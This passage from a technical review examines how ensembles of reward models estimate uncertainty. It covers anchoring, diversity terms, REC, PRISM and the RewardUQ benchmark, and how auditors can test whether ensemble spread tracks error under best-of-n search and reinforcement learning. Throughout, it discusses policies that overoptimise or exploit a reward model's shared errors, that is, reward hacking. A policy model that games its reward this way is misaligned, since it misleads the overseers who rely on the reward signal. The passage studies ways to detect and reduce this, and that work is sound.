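*RewardUQ* probably errs in the opposite direction, with too weak a penalty. Its loss divides the penalty by the number of weights, so the matching value is λ = d/(2nτ²). A head of the kind it describes, reading 2,048 features, has about 280,000 weights (d), and the starting weights in its first layer have a standard deviation of about 0.03 (τ). With the roughly 62,000 comparisons used to tune the settings (n), the formula gives a λ of about 2,400 for that layer. The paper tested only 0, 0.1 and 1, and for two of the ten base models the best setting had no anchor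 penalty.

*RewardUQ* made only a single pass through the data, and a penalty this weak can do little in that time. Most of the heads' remaining spread probably came from their random starting weights and the absence of ordinary weight decay. Builders who train for longer, or retrain the same heads many times, can't rely on these to preserve the spread and should calculate the penalty for their own dataset.

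### Features that no prior can separate

All of these reward heads use the output of one frozen network. If the network gives two answers identical features, the heads can't disagree about which answer is better, whatever their anchors. Adding a prior function that uses the same features doesn't help. At least some members need other information, which could come from a prior function that processes the text itself or from a separately tuned network.

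Tuning the network with adapters only partly solves this. *RewardUQ* trains eight LoRA adapters with the same anchored loss. An adapter's matrix B usually starts at zero, so penalising distance from the starting weights pulls all the adapters back toward the same frozen network. The penalty therefore anchors the members to different random heads but to the same features.

Fine-tuning whole copies of one pretrained model has the same problem, since nearly all their starting weights are identical. Anchoring inside the network requires drawing a different anchor for each member, for example by giving each member's B different random values. These values must be small enough to preserve what the network learned in pretraining. Adding a prior function to the output avoids this difficulty because it leaves the pretrained weights alone.

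### Priors that vanish between clusters of data

An ensemble whose priors are widely spread before training can still lose that spread in the gaps between training examples. On Diaz-Bone and colleagues' synthetic curve, an ensemble with ordinary random networks as prior functions lost its spread between the clusters of training points, as the plain ensemble had.

This is because their random networks were almost straight lines over the range of the data. A straight line has only two unknowns, its height and its slope, so its values at two points determine it everywhere in between. A trainable network that learns to cancel such a prior at two clusters is therefore likely to cancel it across the gap between them.

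Diaz-Bone and colleagues replaced these networks with sums of random waves,

g(x) = √(2/m) Σᵢ cos(ωᵢ·x + bᵢ),

with m waves, random phases bᵢ and random frequencies ωᵢ. If the frequencies are normal with standard deviation 1/ℓ, the correlation between the prior's values at two points a distance D apart is approximately exp(−D²/(2ℓ²)). The lengthscale ℓ therefore sets how far a training point reduces the spread around it. On the synthetic curve, the ensemble with this prior kept a spread that grew with distance from the data.

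Suppose that the data fix the curve at two points ten units apart. The table gives the standard deviation that an ideal Bayesian fit would leave halfway between them, as a share of the prior's:

| Prior | Spread left at the midpoint |
|---|---|
| Random straight line | 0% |
| Random waves, ℓ = 10 | 17% |
| Random waves, ℓ = 5 | 59% |
| Random waves, ℓ = 1 | 100% |

The lengthscale can also be too short. If ℓ is much smaller than the distance between any two responses, every new response, even a close paraphrase of one in the training data, gets the full prior spread, so the spread no longer separates familiar responses from unfamiliar ones.

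The formula also assumes that nearby inputs should get similar scores. This is plausible for the positions and velocities in Diaz-Bone and colleagues' control tasks, but less certain for a language model's features, where two answers that differ by one crucial word may lie very close together. Diaz-Bone and colleagues warn that their simple smoothness assumption may become limiting with more dimensions or learned features, and they did not test it on reward models.

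A wave prior could make one kind of shared error easier to notice. In the earlier example, five members all extended the same length trend too far and gave a worthless summary of length 4 an average score of 4.0, with a standard deviation of only 0.57. Anchoring their slopes would have changed little, because the comparisons had already fixed the slopes fairly well. A wave prior with a standard deviation of 1 and a short lengthscale would raise the standard deviation of the scores at that length to about 1.15. The average would still be about 4.0, because the trained part of each member would still extend the trend, but a penalty of three and a half standard deviations, rather than seven, would cancel it.

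## Training members to disagree

Anchoring gives each ensemble member its own prior and then leaves the data to pull the members together. Diversity regularisation also pushes them apart during training. In its simplest form, the builder minimises

average loss of the members − γ × D,

where D measures how much the members differ and γ is a positive weight. The builder has to train the members together, because D depends on all of them.

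Methods differ mainly in what D compares. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) lists four options: the members' weights, their internal features, the gradients of their outputs with respect to the input, and the functions they compute. A reward model's function assigns a score to each response, so only the last option acts directly on the spread of the members' scores.

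### Repulsion between weights and between functions

D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, add a repulsive force to each training step. They measure how close two members' weights are by

k(wᵢ, wⱼ) = exp(−‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²/h),

where h sets the range of the force. Each step improves a member's fit and also lowers its closeness to the others. For two members a distance D apart, the push is proportional to (2D/h) exp(−D²/h). With h = 1 this is 0.86 at a distance of 0.7, 0.07 at a distance of 2 and almost nothing at 3, so the members don't separate without limit. With a suitable normalisation and an unlimited number of members, they become samples from the Bayesian posterior.

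Different weights don't guarantee different scores. If two hidden units swap places, along with their connections, the network's weights change but its function stays the same. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also apply the repulsive force to functions, by comparing the members' outputs on a batch of training inputs. In a one-dimensional regression test, this version came close to a reference posterior, while plain ensembles and weight repulsion showed too little uncertainty in the gaps between data points. But members that differ on that batch may still agree elsewhere, including on the responses a policy later generates.

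### The nuclear norm in UP-RLHF

Zhai and colleagues suspected that their plain adapters were too alike, so their method, UP-RLHF, adds a term that acts on the adapters' weights. Each adapter adds a product BA to the network, where A projects the layer's input onto r directions. The method stacks the A matrices of all N members into one matrix with N × r rows. This matrix has rank r if all the members use the same directions and rank N × r if all their directions are different.

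Rank is hard to optimise, so they replace it with the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. They divide this by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, so that the term can't grow just because the weights do. For two members with one row each, both of length 1, the ratio depends on the angle between the rows:

| Cosine between the rows | Singular values | Nuclear norm / Frobenius norm |
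|---|---|---|
| 1 (same direction) | 1.41, 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.34, 0.45 | 1.26 |
| 0 (perpendicular) | 1, 1 | 1.41 |

The printed loss adds this ratio to the log-likelihood of the comparisons, and both are quantities to maximise. Code that minimises the negative log-likelihood must subtract the ratio instead.

Random rows in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. For five adapters of rank 8 on a layer with 4,096 inputs, the ratio starts at about 99.9 per cent of its maximum. The term therefore can't add much diversity at the start, and probably works by stopping the adapters from drifting toward the same directions later.

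Members that read different directions can be useful even if they agree on all the training data. Suppose accurate answers in the training comparisons are also always well organised, and one member scores accuracy while another scores organisation. Their scores match until a policy writes a well-organised wrong answer. However, two perpendicular directions might also carry the same information about every response, including new ones, and the nuclear norm doesn't distinguish the two cases.

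The ablation compares five-member ensembles with and without the term:

| Base model | Ensemble | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 330 million parameters | Plain adapters | 69.7% | 0.480 |
| OPT, 330 million parameters | With diversity term | 69.7% | 0.481 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Plain adapters | 71.0% | 0.496 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | With diversity term | 72.0% | 0.485 |

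The term did no harm and may have helped the larger model slightly. But both measures use the members' average reward, so neither measures the spread. A single extreme pair can also distort the calibration figures, because Zhai and colleagues rescaled each model's rewards so that the largest difference in the test set meant 99 per cent confidence.

In their summarisation task, the spread rose gradually with the diversity term as the policy moved away from its starting point, whereas the plain ensemble's spread rose sharply early on. A policy trained on the diverse ensemble's average reward still overoptimised badly, and only subtracting the spread from the reward prevented this.

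Anyone who uses this method should check each member's accuracy separately, because the loss is applied to the average of the members' rewards. If one member scores the preferred response 3 points above the other response and a second member scores it 1 point below, the loss is the same as if both had scored it 1 point above.

### Temperature control

Şuteu and Şerban (2026), in *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, let the builder choose how far members share features. Their members use one network and differ only in their final layers and in the normalisation layers, which rescale each feature. Member m gives each feature an importance sₘ between 0 and 1. For each feature, the method computes every member's share,

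pₘ = exp(sₘ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ),

and adds a positive multiple of Σ log pₘ to the loss. This sum is largest when all M members use the feature equally, so minimising it concentrates the feature in fewer members. Its slope with respect to sₘ is (1 − M pₘ)/τ.

The temperature τ controls how strong the push is. Suppose four members assign importances of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 to a feature. At τ = 0.1, the slope for the leading member is −9.0, so training strongly raises its importance and lowers the others'. At τ = 1, the slope is only −0.08.

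In image classification, accuracy and calibration varied smoothly with the temperature, and an intermediate temperature worked best. The similarity of the members' importances had an absolute correlation of about 0.85 with the diversity of their predictions. So in this method, unlike weight repulsion in general, differences in weights predicted differences in output well.

The members were less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Şuteu and Şerban applied the method to a pretrained image network and fine-tuned it on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Calibration error fell to 1.1 per cent, from 4.1 for a single model. But the ensemble was slightly worse than the single model at separating familiar images from similar unfamiliar ones, scoring 78.0 against 79.0 on a scale where chance is 50. Şuteu and Şerban explain that the members can only reweight features that the shared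 network already produces, which also limits reward heads on a frozen network. On film-review text, the ensemble was better than the single model at detecting unfamiliar inputs, scoring 75.4 against 70.2. Şuteu and Şerban did not test reward models.

### Why REC needs a spread target

REC (Reward Ensemble under Confidence) sets a target for the spread of the rewards themselves. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, designed it to train drones from comparisons between short flights. Small networks score every time step, and REC treats the reward at that step as a normal variable whose mean and standard deviation are those of the members' scores. Adding up the steps gives each flight a mean m and a standard deviation s. The predicted probability that flight 1 is preferred is

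Φ((m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training minimises the negative log of the probability given to the label.

Putting the spread in the likelihood creates a pressure toward collapse. Suppose the two means differ by 1:

| Combined standard deviation | Loss if the order is right | Loss if the order is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 1.84 |
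| 0.5 | 0.02 | 3.78 |

Closer agreement among the members lowers the loss on correctly ordered pairs and raises it on wrongly ordered ones. If every difference has size 1 and 80 per cent of the pairs are in the right order, the loss is lowest at a standard deviation of 1.19. At 98 per cent it is lowest at 0.49, and at 100 per cent it keeps falling as the standard deviation goes to zero. Reward networks that train for 100 epochs on at most 1,000 comparisons, as REC's do, may well order nearly all of them correctly. The loss then favours collapse even if the members are inaccurate on new flights.

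If an ensemble collapses, Merk and colleagues' formula becomes a hard step, which gives every preference a probability of 0 or 1. Collapse would therefore be worse than they suggest, since they write that a collapsed ensemble would recover the Bradley-Terry model.

To prevent it, REC adds the term

(s̄ − 0.05)²,

where s̄ is the average standard deviation over all time steps in the comparison data. This stops the members from becoming identical, but it doesn't fix how confident they are. The likelihood depends only on the ratio of the difference in means to the spread, so the members can hold their spread at 0.05 while the differences between flights grow. Unless the networks bound their rewards, the predicted preferences can still approach certainty.

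Summing over time steps adds more false confidence, because REC assumes that errors at different steps are independent. Under that assumption, a standard deviation of 0.05 per step gives 0.35 for a 50-step flight. If each member's error persists from step to step, the standard deviation for the flight is 2.5.

REC's results don't show whether the target helps, because Merk and colleagues did not test it separately from the likelihood. On the drone task, the new likelihood raised the score from 239 to 281, but the standard deviations over three seeds were 158 and 187. REC also adds a reward for disagreement to encourage exploration, whereas a conservative objective would penalise it, so the experiments don't show whether the ensemble's spread would protect against overoptimisation.

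### Equal spread with different information

A target for the average spread leaves open where the members disagree. Suppose two members both give a correct answer 1 point, a weak answer 0 and a padded answer 2. The true qualities are 1, 0 and 0, so both members overrate the padded answer by 2. The builder then adds a term that requires an average standard deviation of 0.5. The members can satisfy it in at least three ways without changing their average scores:

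| Response | Error of the average | Spread from constant offsets | Spread from an irrelevant feature | Informative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Weak answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Padded answer | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

In the constant-offset case, one member adds 0.5 to every reward and the other subtracts 0.5. Their preferences remain identical, but they fully satisfy the disagreement term. REC allows this solution too. A constant added at every step cancels when REC compares the mean rewards of two equally long flights, but it still counts toward the spread. The builder can prevent this by computing the spread from each member's predicted difference between the two flights.

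The irrelevant feature could be a stock opening phrase that the correct and weak answers share, which one member rewards and the other penalizes. This disagreement remains after offsets are removed, and it makes the spread misleading. If the policy's reward is the average minus one standard deviation, the padded answer beats the correct one by 1.75 points, compared with 1 point before the builder added the term. With the informative spread, the correct answer wins by 0.5. All three ensembles have the same average spread, so the term does not favor the informative one during training.

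### PRISM's experts

A reward model can also predict its own uncertainty for each response, so the builder doesn't have to set one average for all of them. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, train eight linear heads, called experts, on a frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model. For each response, an expert outputs a mean reward μ and a standard deviation s between 0.3 and 5. Its predicted probability for the preferred response is approximately

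σ((μ⁺ − μ⁻) / √(1 + (π/8)(s₊² + s₋²))).

The 1 under the square root means that this formula, unlike REC's, does approach the Bradley-Terry model as the standard deviations go to zero. The same incentive is still present, as two cases show:

| Expert's score difference for the pair | Loss with both standard deviations at 0.3 | Loss with both at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points in the right direction | 0.14 | 0.50 |
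| 2 points in the wrong direction | 2.07 | 0.94 |

An expert lowers its loss by reducing its standard deviations on pairs that it orders correctly and raising them on the others. Higher standard deviations also reduce the updates to its mean rewards, because the gradient for those rewards contains the factor 1/√(1 + (π/8)(s₊² + s₋²)), which falls from 0.97 to 0.22 as the standard deviations rise from their lower bound to their upper bound. An expert that gives humour high rewards therefore changes little when labellers prefer a safe but dull joke, and another expert can learn that preference. Training maximises the likelihood of the experts' mixture, so the loss on a pair stays fairly low if one expert predicts the label well. Afterwards, a small router learns how much weight to give each expert for each prompt.

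The experts specialised. On a synthetic dataset in which every preference reverses under a different criterion, their scores split into two groups that were strongly negatively correlated with each other, though on ordinary helpfulness ratings the experts' scores correlated positively. Specialising did not hurt accuracy, as PRISM scored 91.8 per cent on RewardBench, compared with 89.9 for a single head.

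Zhou and colleagues call the predicted variance epistemic uncertainty, but the term doesn't fit well because the variance also stays high where labellers value different things, and more labels wouldn't change that.

The predicted uncertainty was also 25 per cent higher on RewardBench than on the helpfulness ratings used in training, as one would want on unfamiliar data. But this compares averages, so it doesn't show whether the uncertainty is highest on the responses that PRISM misjudges. The loss doesn't train the variance on unfamiliar responses, so its value there depends on how a linear head extrapolates.

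Three policy models trained with reinforcement learning scored 3.75, 6.55 and 20.2 on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, when the reward used the variances. They scored 3.05, 6.15 and 19.2 when the reward was the router-weighted average of the same experts' mean rewards. The variances may explain the gain, but the reward that used them also compared each response with a baseline response and capped extreme values.

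### The cost of forced disagreement

The most serious objection to diversity terms is that they can make the members worse. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained nearly 600 ensembles of classifiers with terms that encouraged or discouraged different predictions on the training data. Encouraging differences helped small networks but harmed large ones, while discouraging differences was often harmless.

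They explain the result with an identity:

ensemble loss = average loss of the members − diversity.

More diversity lowers the ensemble's loss only if diversity rises by more than the members' average loss. Large networks already make many confident, correct predictions, whose probabilities have little room to rise. Suppose two members each give the correct class a probability of 0.98, and a diversity term moves these probabilities to 0.999 and 0.80. Diversity rises by 0.006, but the members' average loss rises by 0.092, so the ensemble's loss goes from 0.02 to 0.11.

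Reward ensembles usually average scores instead of probabilities, which changes this calculation. A predicted preference of 0.98 corresponds to a lead of 3.9 points. If one member's lead moves to 5.9 and the other's to 1.9, the average is still 3.9, so the ensemble's prediction stays the same even though the second member has become worse. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanisms may not apply to averaged scores, and they did not study terms that act on weights or features. They also judged ensembles by their predictions, not by whether disagreement helped detect errors, and someone who wants to detect errors might accept slightly less accurate members.

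In over 1,000 ensembles formed from 304 separately trained networks, mixing architectures brought slight gains. Using stronger networks brought much larger gains, even though stronger networks disagreed less.

Even if the loss of accuracy is acceptable, disagreement on the training data may not carry over to the policy's responses. In the earlier example with two features, the training pairs varied only in answer quality, and weight decay brought both heads to the weights (1.31, 0), with no weight on tables. Suppose the builder now rewards the variance between the heads' predicted differences on those pairs. If γ is below about 0.09, heads that start close together still converge. Above that, they separate without limit, because the reward grows with the square of the distance between them, the Bradley-Terry loss eventually grows only linearly, and the weight decay is too weak to make up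 the difference. The term doesn't change the table weights at any value of γ. Even when the heads separate, then, they disagree only about answer quality and still agree about tables, which the comparisons don't cover.

### Unlabelled responses

Builders can respond to this objection by applying the diversity term to unlabelled responses, especially those the policy has written. In the two-feature example, the builder could add an unlabelled pair in which one response has three units of table and the other has none. The term now acts on the table weights, and no comparison counteracts it. A reward for variance would have to be tiny, since even γ = 0.001 would overcome the weight decay and push the heads' weights apart without limit. Setting a target for the standard deviation is safer. With a target of 1.5 on this pair, the heads settle near table weights of 0.5 and −0.5. But the builder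 chose that target, so the resulting spread doesn't measure how wrong the heads are likely to be.

Training members to disagree on inputs beyond the labelled data has some support outside reward modelling. *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles* encourages disagreement across all the inputs a model might meet. In regression tasks, it reports better predictions on unfamiliar inputs without a loss on familiar ones. The approach remains largely untested for language reward models. The term in UP-RLHF compares weights and uses no responses, and PRISM learns from labelled pairs. REC comes closest, because its comparisons include flights by the current policy. It also measures disagreement on unlabelled flights to choose pairs for labelling and to reward exploration, but it applies the spread target only to flights in the labelled comparisons.

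Anyone applying this to a language reward model has to choose the unlabelled responses carefully. If they are all recent outputs of the policy, the members may learn to disagree about anything written in its current style, whether good or bad. The spread would then rise steadily as the policy moves away from its starting point, as it did in UP-RLHF, but would add little to what the KL divergence already measures. Including good and bad responses in the same style doesn't solve this by itself, because the disagreement term doesn't distinguish between them. The builder needs quality labels for at least some of these responses to check whether the members disagree more about the ones they misjudge.

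## Testing whether the spread tracks error

Any method that trusts scores less when ensemble members disagree assumes that disagreement correlates with error. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), which discounts rewards by ensemble and annotator disagreement, explicitly assumes that the size of the reward's error never exceeds some function of the measured uncertainty. This assumption fails when members share an error, because they can then agree on a wrong score.

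To test whether the spread tracks error, an auditor can put the members' scores on a common scale, then measure agreement and spread on held-out comparisons. The auditor can then repeat those measurements on outputs from increasingly optimised policies and compare the spread with error as measured by an outside check.

### Putting the scores on a common scale

The auditor centres each member's scores and divides them by their standard deviation, as described earlier. The auditor should estimate both corrections on prompts used for neither training nor testing, and then keep them fixed.

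Ranks can't replace scores if the ensemble averages its members' scores, because ranks omit the gap between first and second place, which may be 0.1 points for one member and 3 points for another. Afrin and Shihab suggest isotonic calibration if equal steps in a member's score don't mean equal steps in quality. This method fits a rising curve from the scores to a common measure of quality. The curve can also convert the scores into the units of the outside check, such as the probability that an answer is correct.

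The audit is worth running on the raw scores too. If a trend in the spread disappears once the scores share a scale, the trend came from the units.

### Held-out comparisons

For each prompt, the auditor computes the rank correlation between each pair of members' scores for several responses, then averages over prompts. Pooling all the prompts first would exaggerate agreement. Suppose two members agree exactly on which prompts deserve high scores, with a variance of 4 between prompts, but their scores for responses to the same prompt are unrelated, with a variance of 1. Their pooled correlation is 0.8, but none of that agreement affects which response to a prompt scores highest. Afrin and Shihab cite an audit of 5,000 chatbot prompts in which, for the same reason, a judge's overall correlation with the labels made it look much better at picking the best of four responses than it was.

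The spread is easiest to measure on the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. Each ensemble member predicts this difference, and the auditor takes the standard deviation of the predictions. Any offset that a member adds to all responses to a prompt cancels in the difference.

High agreement is normal at this stage because the comparisons resemble the training data. Disagreement doesn't prove that the spread is useful either. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* measured disagreement among its ten heads on RewardBench's chat, safety and reasoning tasks and concluded that it reflected meaningful differences in what they had learned, but members can differ meaningfully and still be wrong about the same responses. The held-out figures are mainly a baseline for the next step.

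### Outputs from increasingly optimised policies

The auditor now repeats the measurements on responses from saved versions of the policy, using the same prompts and sampling settings for each version. For best-of-n, the auditor can draw 32 candidates once and use the first 2, 4, 8 and 16 for the smaller searches, so that differences between search sizes don't come from drawing new candidates for each size.

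When Eisenstein and colleagues tracked agreement among reward models during training, they included the model that drove training in their average correlations. The policy exploits that model's particular errors, so pairs that include it may agree less than other pairs, and an auditor can report them separately. If the whole ensemble drives training, the auditor can keep one extra model out of the objective and report its agreement with the others separately.

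A smooth reward curve is not evidence of safety. When Rentschler and Roberts replaced one evaluator with four, the reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy on the mathematics problems still collapsed. They could detect the collapse only because they had the correct answers.

### Comparing spread with error

The outside check can be human ratings, an exact verifier such as a mathematical answer key, or a judge that the ensemble doesn't use. The error is the ensemble's average score minus the check's score, after both scores are centred and put on the same scale.

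An obvious test is the correlation between the members' variance and the squared error, but even a perfect ensemble scores well below 1. *POETS* (2026), which tests ensembles of language-model policies on molecular design, points out that this correlation has an upper bound. Suppose the predicted variance v is exactly right for every response, so the squared error is v × Z², where Z is a standard normal variable independent of v. If v has mean m and variance V across responses, its covariance with the squared error is V, and the squared error has variance 3V + 2m². The correlation is therefore

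√(V / (3V + 2m²)),

which can never exceed 1/√3, or about 0.58. It is lower still if the predicted variance changes little between responses:

| Standard deviation of v, relative to its mean | Correlation for a perfect ensemble |
|---|---|
| 0 | undefined, with no relation to detect |
| 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.53 |

The correlation of 0.36 that Gleave and Irving found is therefore weaker evidence against ensembles than it seems. Even a perfect ensemble wouldn't have reached 1 on their test, though the ceiling of 0.58 doesn't apply exactly because they used rank correlation and a different measure of error.

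A better test groups the responses by spread and compares the average squared error with the average variance in each group. If the members were exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, the true reward would behave like one more sample. The expected squared error of J members' average would then be 1 + 1/J times their variance (computed by dividing by J − 1). With five members, the ratio is 1.2. The table compares this ideal ensemble with one whose members also share an extra error of variance 1:

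| Responses, by spread | Variance across members | Squared error, ideal ensemble | Squared error, with extra shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 0.1 | 0.12 | 1.12 |
| Middle third | 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| Highest third | 1.0 | 1.20 | 2.20 |

In the second ensemble, error still rises with spread. But in the third with the lowest spread, where the ensemble seems most reliable, the squared error is 11 times the variance. Afrin and Shihab recommend plotting disagreement against error for all responses and examining those with low disagreement but high error. They also recommend repeating the comparison within groups of similar length, task and initial score, because a spread that only reflects length, for example, gives no more information than a word count.

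### Why one noisy check looks like shared error

Random noise in the check could also explain the last column of that table. If the members shared no extra error but the check had random noise of variance 1, the measured errors would be the same.

Suppose the check reports q + η, where q is the true quality and η is independent noise with variance τ². If ē is the true error of the average score, its measured error is ē − η, which has variance Var(ē) + τ². The noise shifts every member's measured error by the same amount, so it increases this variance without changing the members' spread, just as an error shared by all members would.

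Afrin and Shihab remove this noise with a second check. If the two checks have independent errors η₁ and η₂, the auditor multiplies the two measured errors for each response and averages the products. All the terms containing noise average to zero:

E[(ē − η₁)(ē − η₂)] = Var(ē).

They tested this with 200,000 simulated errors whose true variance was 0.625:

| Noise variance of each check | Estimate from one check | Estimate from two checks |
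|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| 0.25 | 0.871 | 0.622 |
| 0.5 | 1.121 | 0.623 |
| 1 | 1.626 | 0.623 |

The method depends heavily on the checks' errors being independent of each other and of the ensemble's. If two human labellers rate every response, their slips may be independent, but if both favour confident answers, that bias will remain in the estimate. An error that a check shares with the ensemble does more harm. The ensemble's error is ē = c + ū, where c is the members' shared error and ū is the average of their individual errors. If the first check also makes the error c, the ensemble's error measured against that check is only ū. The average product of the two measured errors is then Var(ū), which omits the shared error even if the second check is perfect.

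Afrin and Shihab therefore advise combining checks that work differently, such as an exact verifier and a held-out judge. They also compared two held-out reward models, one based on Llama and one on Mistral, by having each score eight responses per prompt from a small Qwen model. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, the measured loss from using the ensemble's choice was 4.0 when scored by one model and 7.3 when scored by the other. An auditor who uses a single learned judge for open-ended writing could therefore reach a very different conclusion with another judge.

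### Collapse, shared error and mere offsets

Taken together, the measurements separate the failures:

| Pattern | Rank correlation within prompts | Spread before centring | Spread after centring | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mere offsets | High | Large | Small | Error stays small |
| Collapse | High, even on unfamiliar responses | Small, unless offsets remain | Small | Error grows and spread does not |
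| Shared error in members that differ | Moderate, and may fall | Moderate | Moderate | Large errors even where spread is small |
| Useful spread | Falls on unfamiliar responses | Grows | Grows | Error grows in step with spread |

Constant offsets between members' scores can hide collapse, because the raw spread may stay large even after the members have come to rank all responses identically. Centring each member's scores removes the offsets, but the auditor still needs unfamiliar responses and an outside check to tell a collapsed ensemble from one whose members agree because they are right.

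### The RewardUQ benchmark

*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, compared four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty:

- twenty small heads on a frozen language model, with the anchored loss described earlier;
- eight LoRA adapters, each with its own linear head;
- dropout in a model tuned directly on comparisons, with 20 random variants as members;
- a Bayesian linear head, a single head whose uncertainty comes from a formula and is largest in feature directions that the training comparisons cover poorly.

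The researchers trained these on three datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. The base models were general Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork models that another team had already tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. Adapters and dropout took more compute to train, so the researchers included them only for models with up to 4 billion parameters.

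*RewardUQ* measures accuracy as the share of pairs ranked correctly. It also counts how many confident predictions, where the intervals around the two rewards don't overlap, are correct and how many are wrong. For calibration, it compares predicted preferences with how often they were right. A second calibration measure applies to the intervals. If the lower bound for a group of predictions averages 70 per cent but only 60 per cent are right, the group contributes an error of 0.10. If 80 per cent are right, it contributes no error.

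The Bayesian head ranked highest in most settings but fell behind the small heads when both were trained on the 62,000-comparison dataset. Both did much better with the Skywork models than with general models, where they did worse than adapters and dropout, which tune the network itself. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence in larger models. Calibration error was mostly below 0.10 for all four methods, so it barely distinguished them.

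The rankings depend on a combined score. With accuracy w, a share T of all pairs confident and correct, and a share F confident and wrong, the score is

T / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − F / ((1 − w) + 0.2w).

This can favour a collapsed ensemble. Take two ensembles that are each right on 90 per cent of pairs:

| Ensemble | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Error rate when confident | Combined score |
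|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed, confident about everything | 90% | 10% | 10% | 0.62 |
| Informative spread | 54% | 2% | 3.6% | 0.52 |

The second ensemble's confidence is far more trustworthy, but the ensemble ranks lower because it is confident less often. *RewardUQ* limited calibration error when choosing settings, but those limits wouldn't exclude the collapsed ensemble if its average predictions were well calibrated. Someone who wants a warning signal should therefore check the confident-wrong rate separately.

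The width of the intervals also affects the comparison between methods. *RewardUQ* used two standard deviations on either side for the small heads and dropout, but only half a standard deviation for the Bayesian head. Each interval surrounds a single reward, so it includes any offset that would cancel when two rewards are compared. For three of the ten base models, the best setting for the small heads had no centring term.

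*RewardUQ* leaves out policy optimisation to evaluate the uncertainty estimates without the complications of reinforcement learning. Its results cover the held-out step of the audit and a comparison with labels on fixed pairs. They don't show whether a method that ranks well in these tests would detect the responses that an optimised policy learns to write.

### Afrin and Shihab's audit of real judges

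In August 2026, Afrin and Shihab published two audits under best-of-n search. They used five reward models as judges: three built on DeBERTa (an older language model), one on Gemma and one on Mistral. In the first audit, two small models with 360 and 500 million parameters wrote up to 32 responses per prompt, and a separate reward model based on Llama served as the quality check.

The panel of four judges (two DeBERTa models, Gemma and Mistral) was worth about 1.5 independent judges. Compared with one DeBERTa judge, with 32 candidates:

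| Response writer | Measure | One judge | Four judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 360 million parameters | Overstatement of the chosen response | 1.19 | 0.80 |
| | Loss against the best candidate | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5, 500 million parameters | Overstatement of the chosen response | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| | Loss against the best candidate | 1.72 | 1.45 |

The panel reduced overstatement by a third to a half, but reduced the loss in quality by only 10 to 16 per cent. The audit compared one judge with one panel, so some of the improvement may come from which judges were on the panel rather than how many there were.

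The figure of 1.5 sounds worse than it is, partly because noise in the single check counts as shared error and lowers the estimate. With the first writer, the measured error variance of the panel's average was 1.09. If 0.5 of that were noise in the check, the panel would be worth about 2.0 judges. Even an ideal panel of four would be worth only 1.6, because exact posterior samples all share the posterior mean's error, which gives their errors a correlation of 0.5. A low effective number limits what averaging can achieve, but showing that the spread is too small requires comparing it with squared error.

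The second audit used the correct answers to GSM8K problems as an exact check. The smaller model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 problems. Afrin and Shihab used 120 problems to fit the combining rules, 80 for a statistical certificate and 120 for the final test. They formed all 31 possible panels from the five judges, which separates the effect of panel size from the effect of which judges are on the panel.

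On average, the five-judge panel chose correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 5.8). It reduced overstatement more clearly, by 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.080 to 0.139).

They also compared ways of combining the five scores. Besides CARE, which models the judges' shared influences, these included covariance weighting, which chooses weights to minimise the estimated error variance of the combined score. On the 120 test problems, the rules chose this many correct answers:

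| Combining rule | Correct answers chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single judge, picked beforehand | 9 |
| CARE | 11 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| Covariance weighting | 13 |
| Lowest of the five scores | 13 |
| Mean minus a penalty for disagreement | 13 |

No rule differed reliably from the plain mean on quality. The best single judge overstated its choices by 0.104 more than the mean did, and every other rule except covariance weighting also overstated its choices more than the mean did.

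These results are too weak to show that the combining rules are equally good. The small model that wrote the responses got only about 3 per cent of them right, and only 44 of the 120 test problems had a correct candidate to choose. The interval for the weighted rules runs from 1.7 points worse than the mean to 4.2 points better. The test also covers only one task, one response model and a search of at most 32 candidates, so it provides little evidence about a policy trained for thousands of steps.

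### The certificate with 80 pairs

Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn the two-check method into a guarantee about overstatement on new prompts. Their certificate uses two responses to each prompt. Under each check, the auditor subtracts one response's measured error from the other's, which removes the prompt's offset. Half the product of the two differences, averaged over prompts, estimates the error variance. The auditor then adds a safety margin for having only m pairs. With scores limited to between 0 and 1 and a 2.5 per cent chance of failure, the margin is

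4 × √(log(1/0.025) / (2m)).

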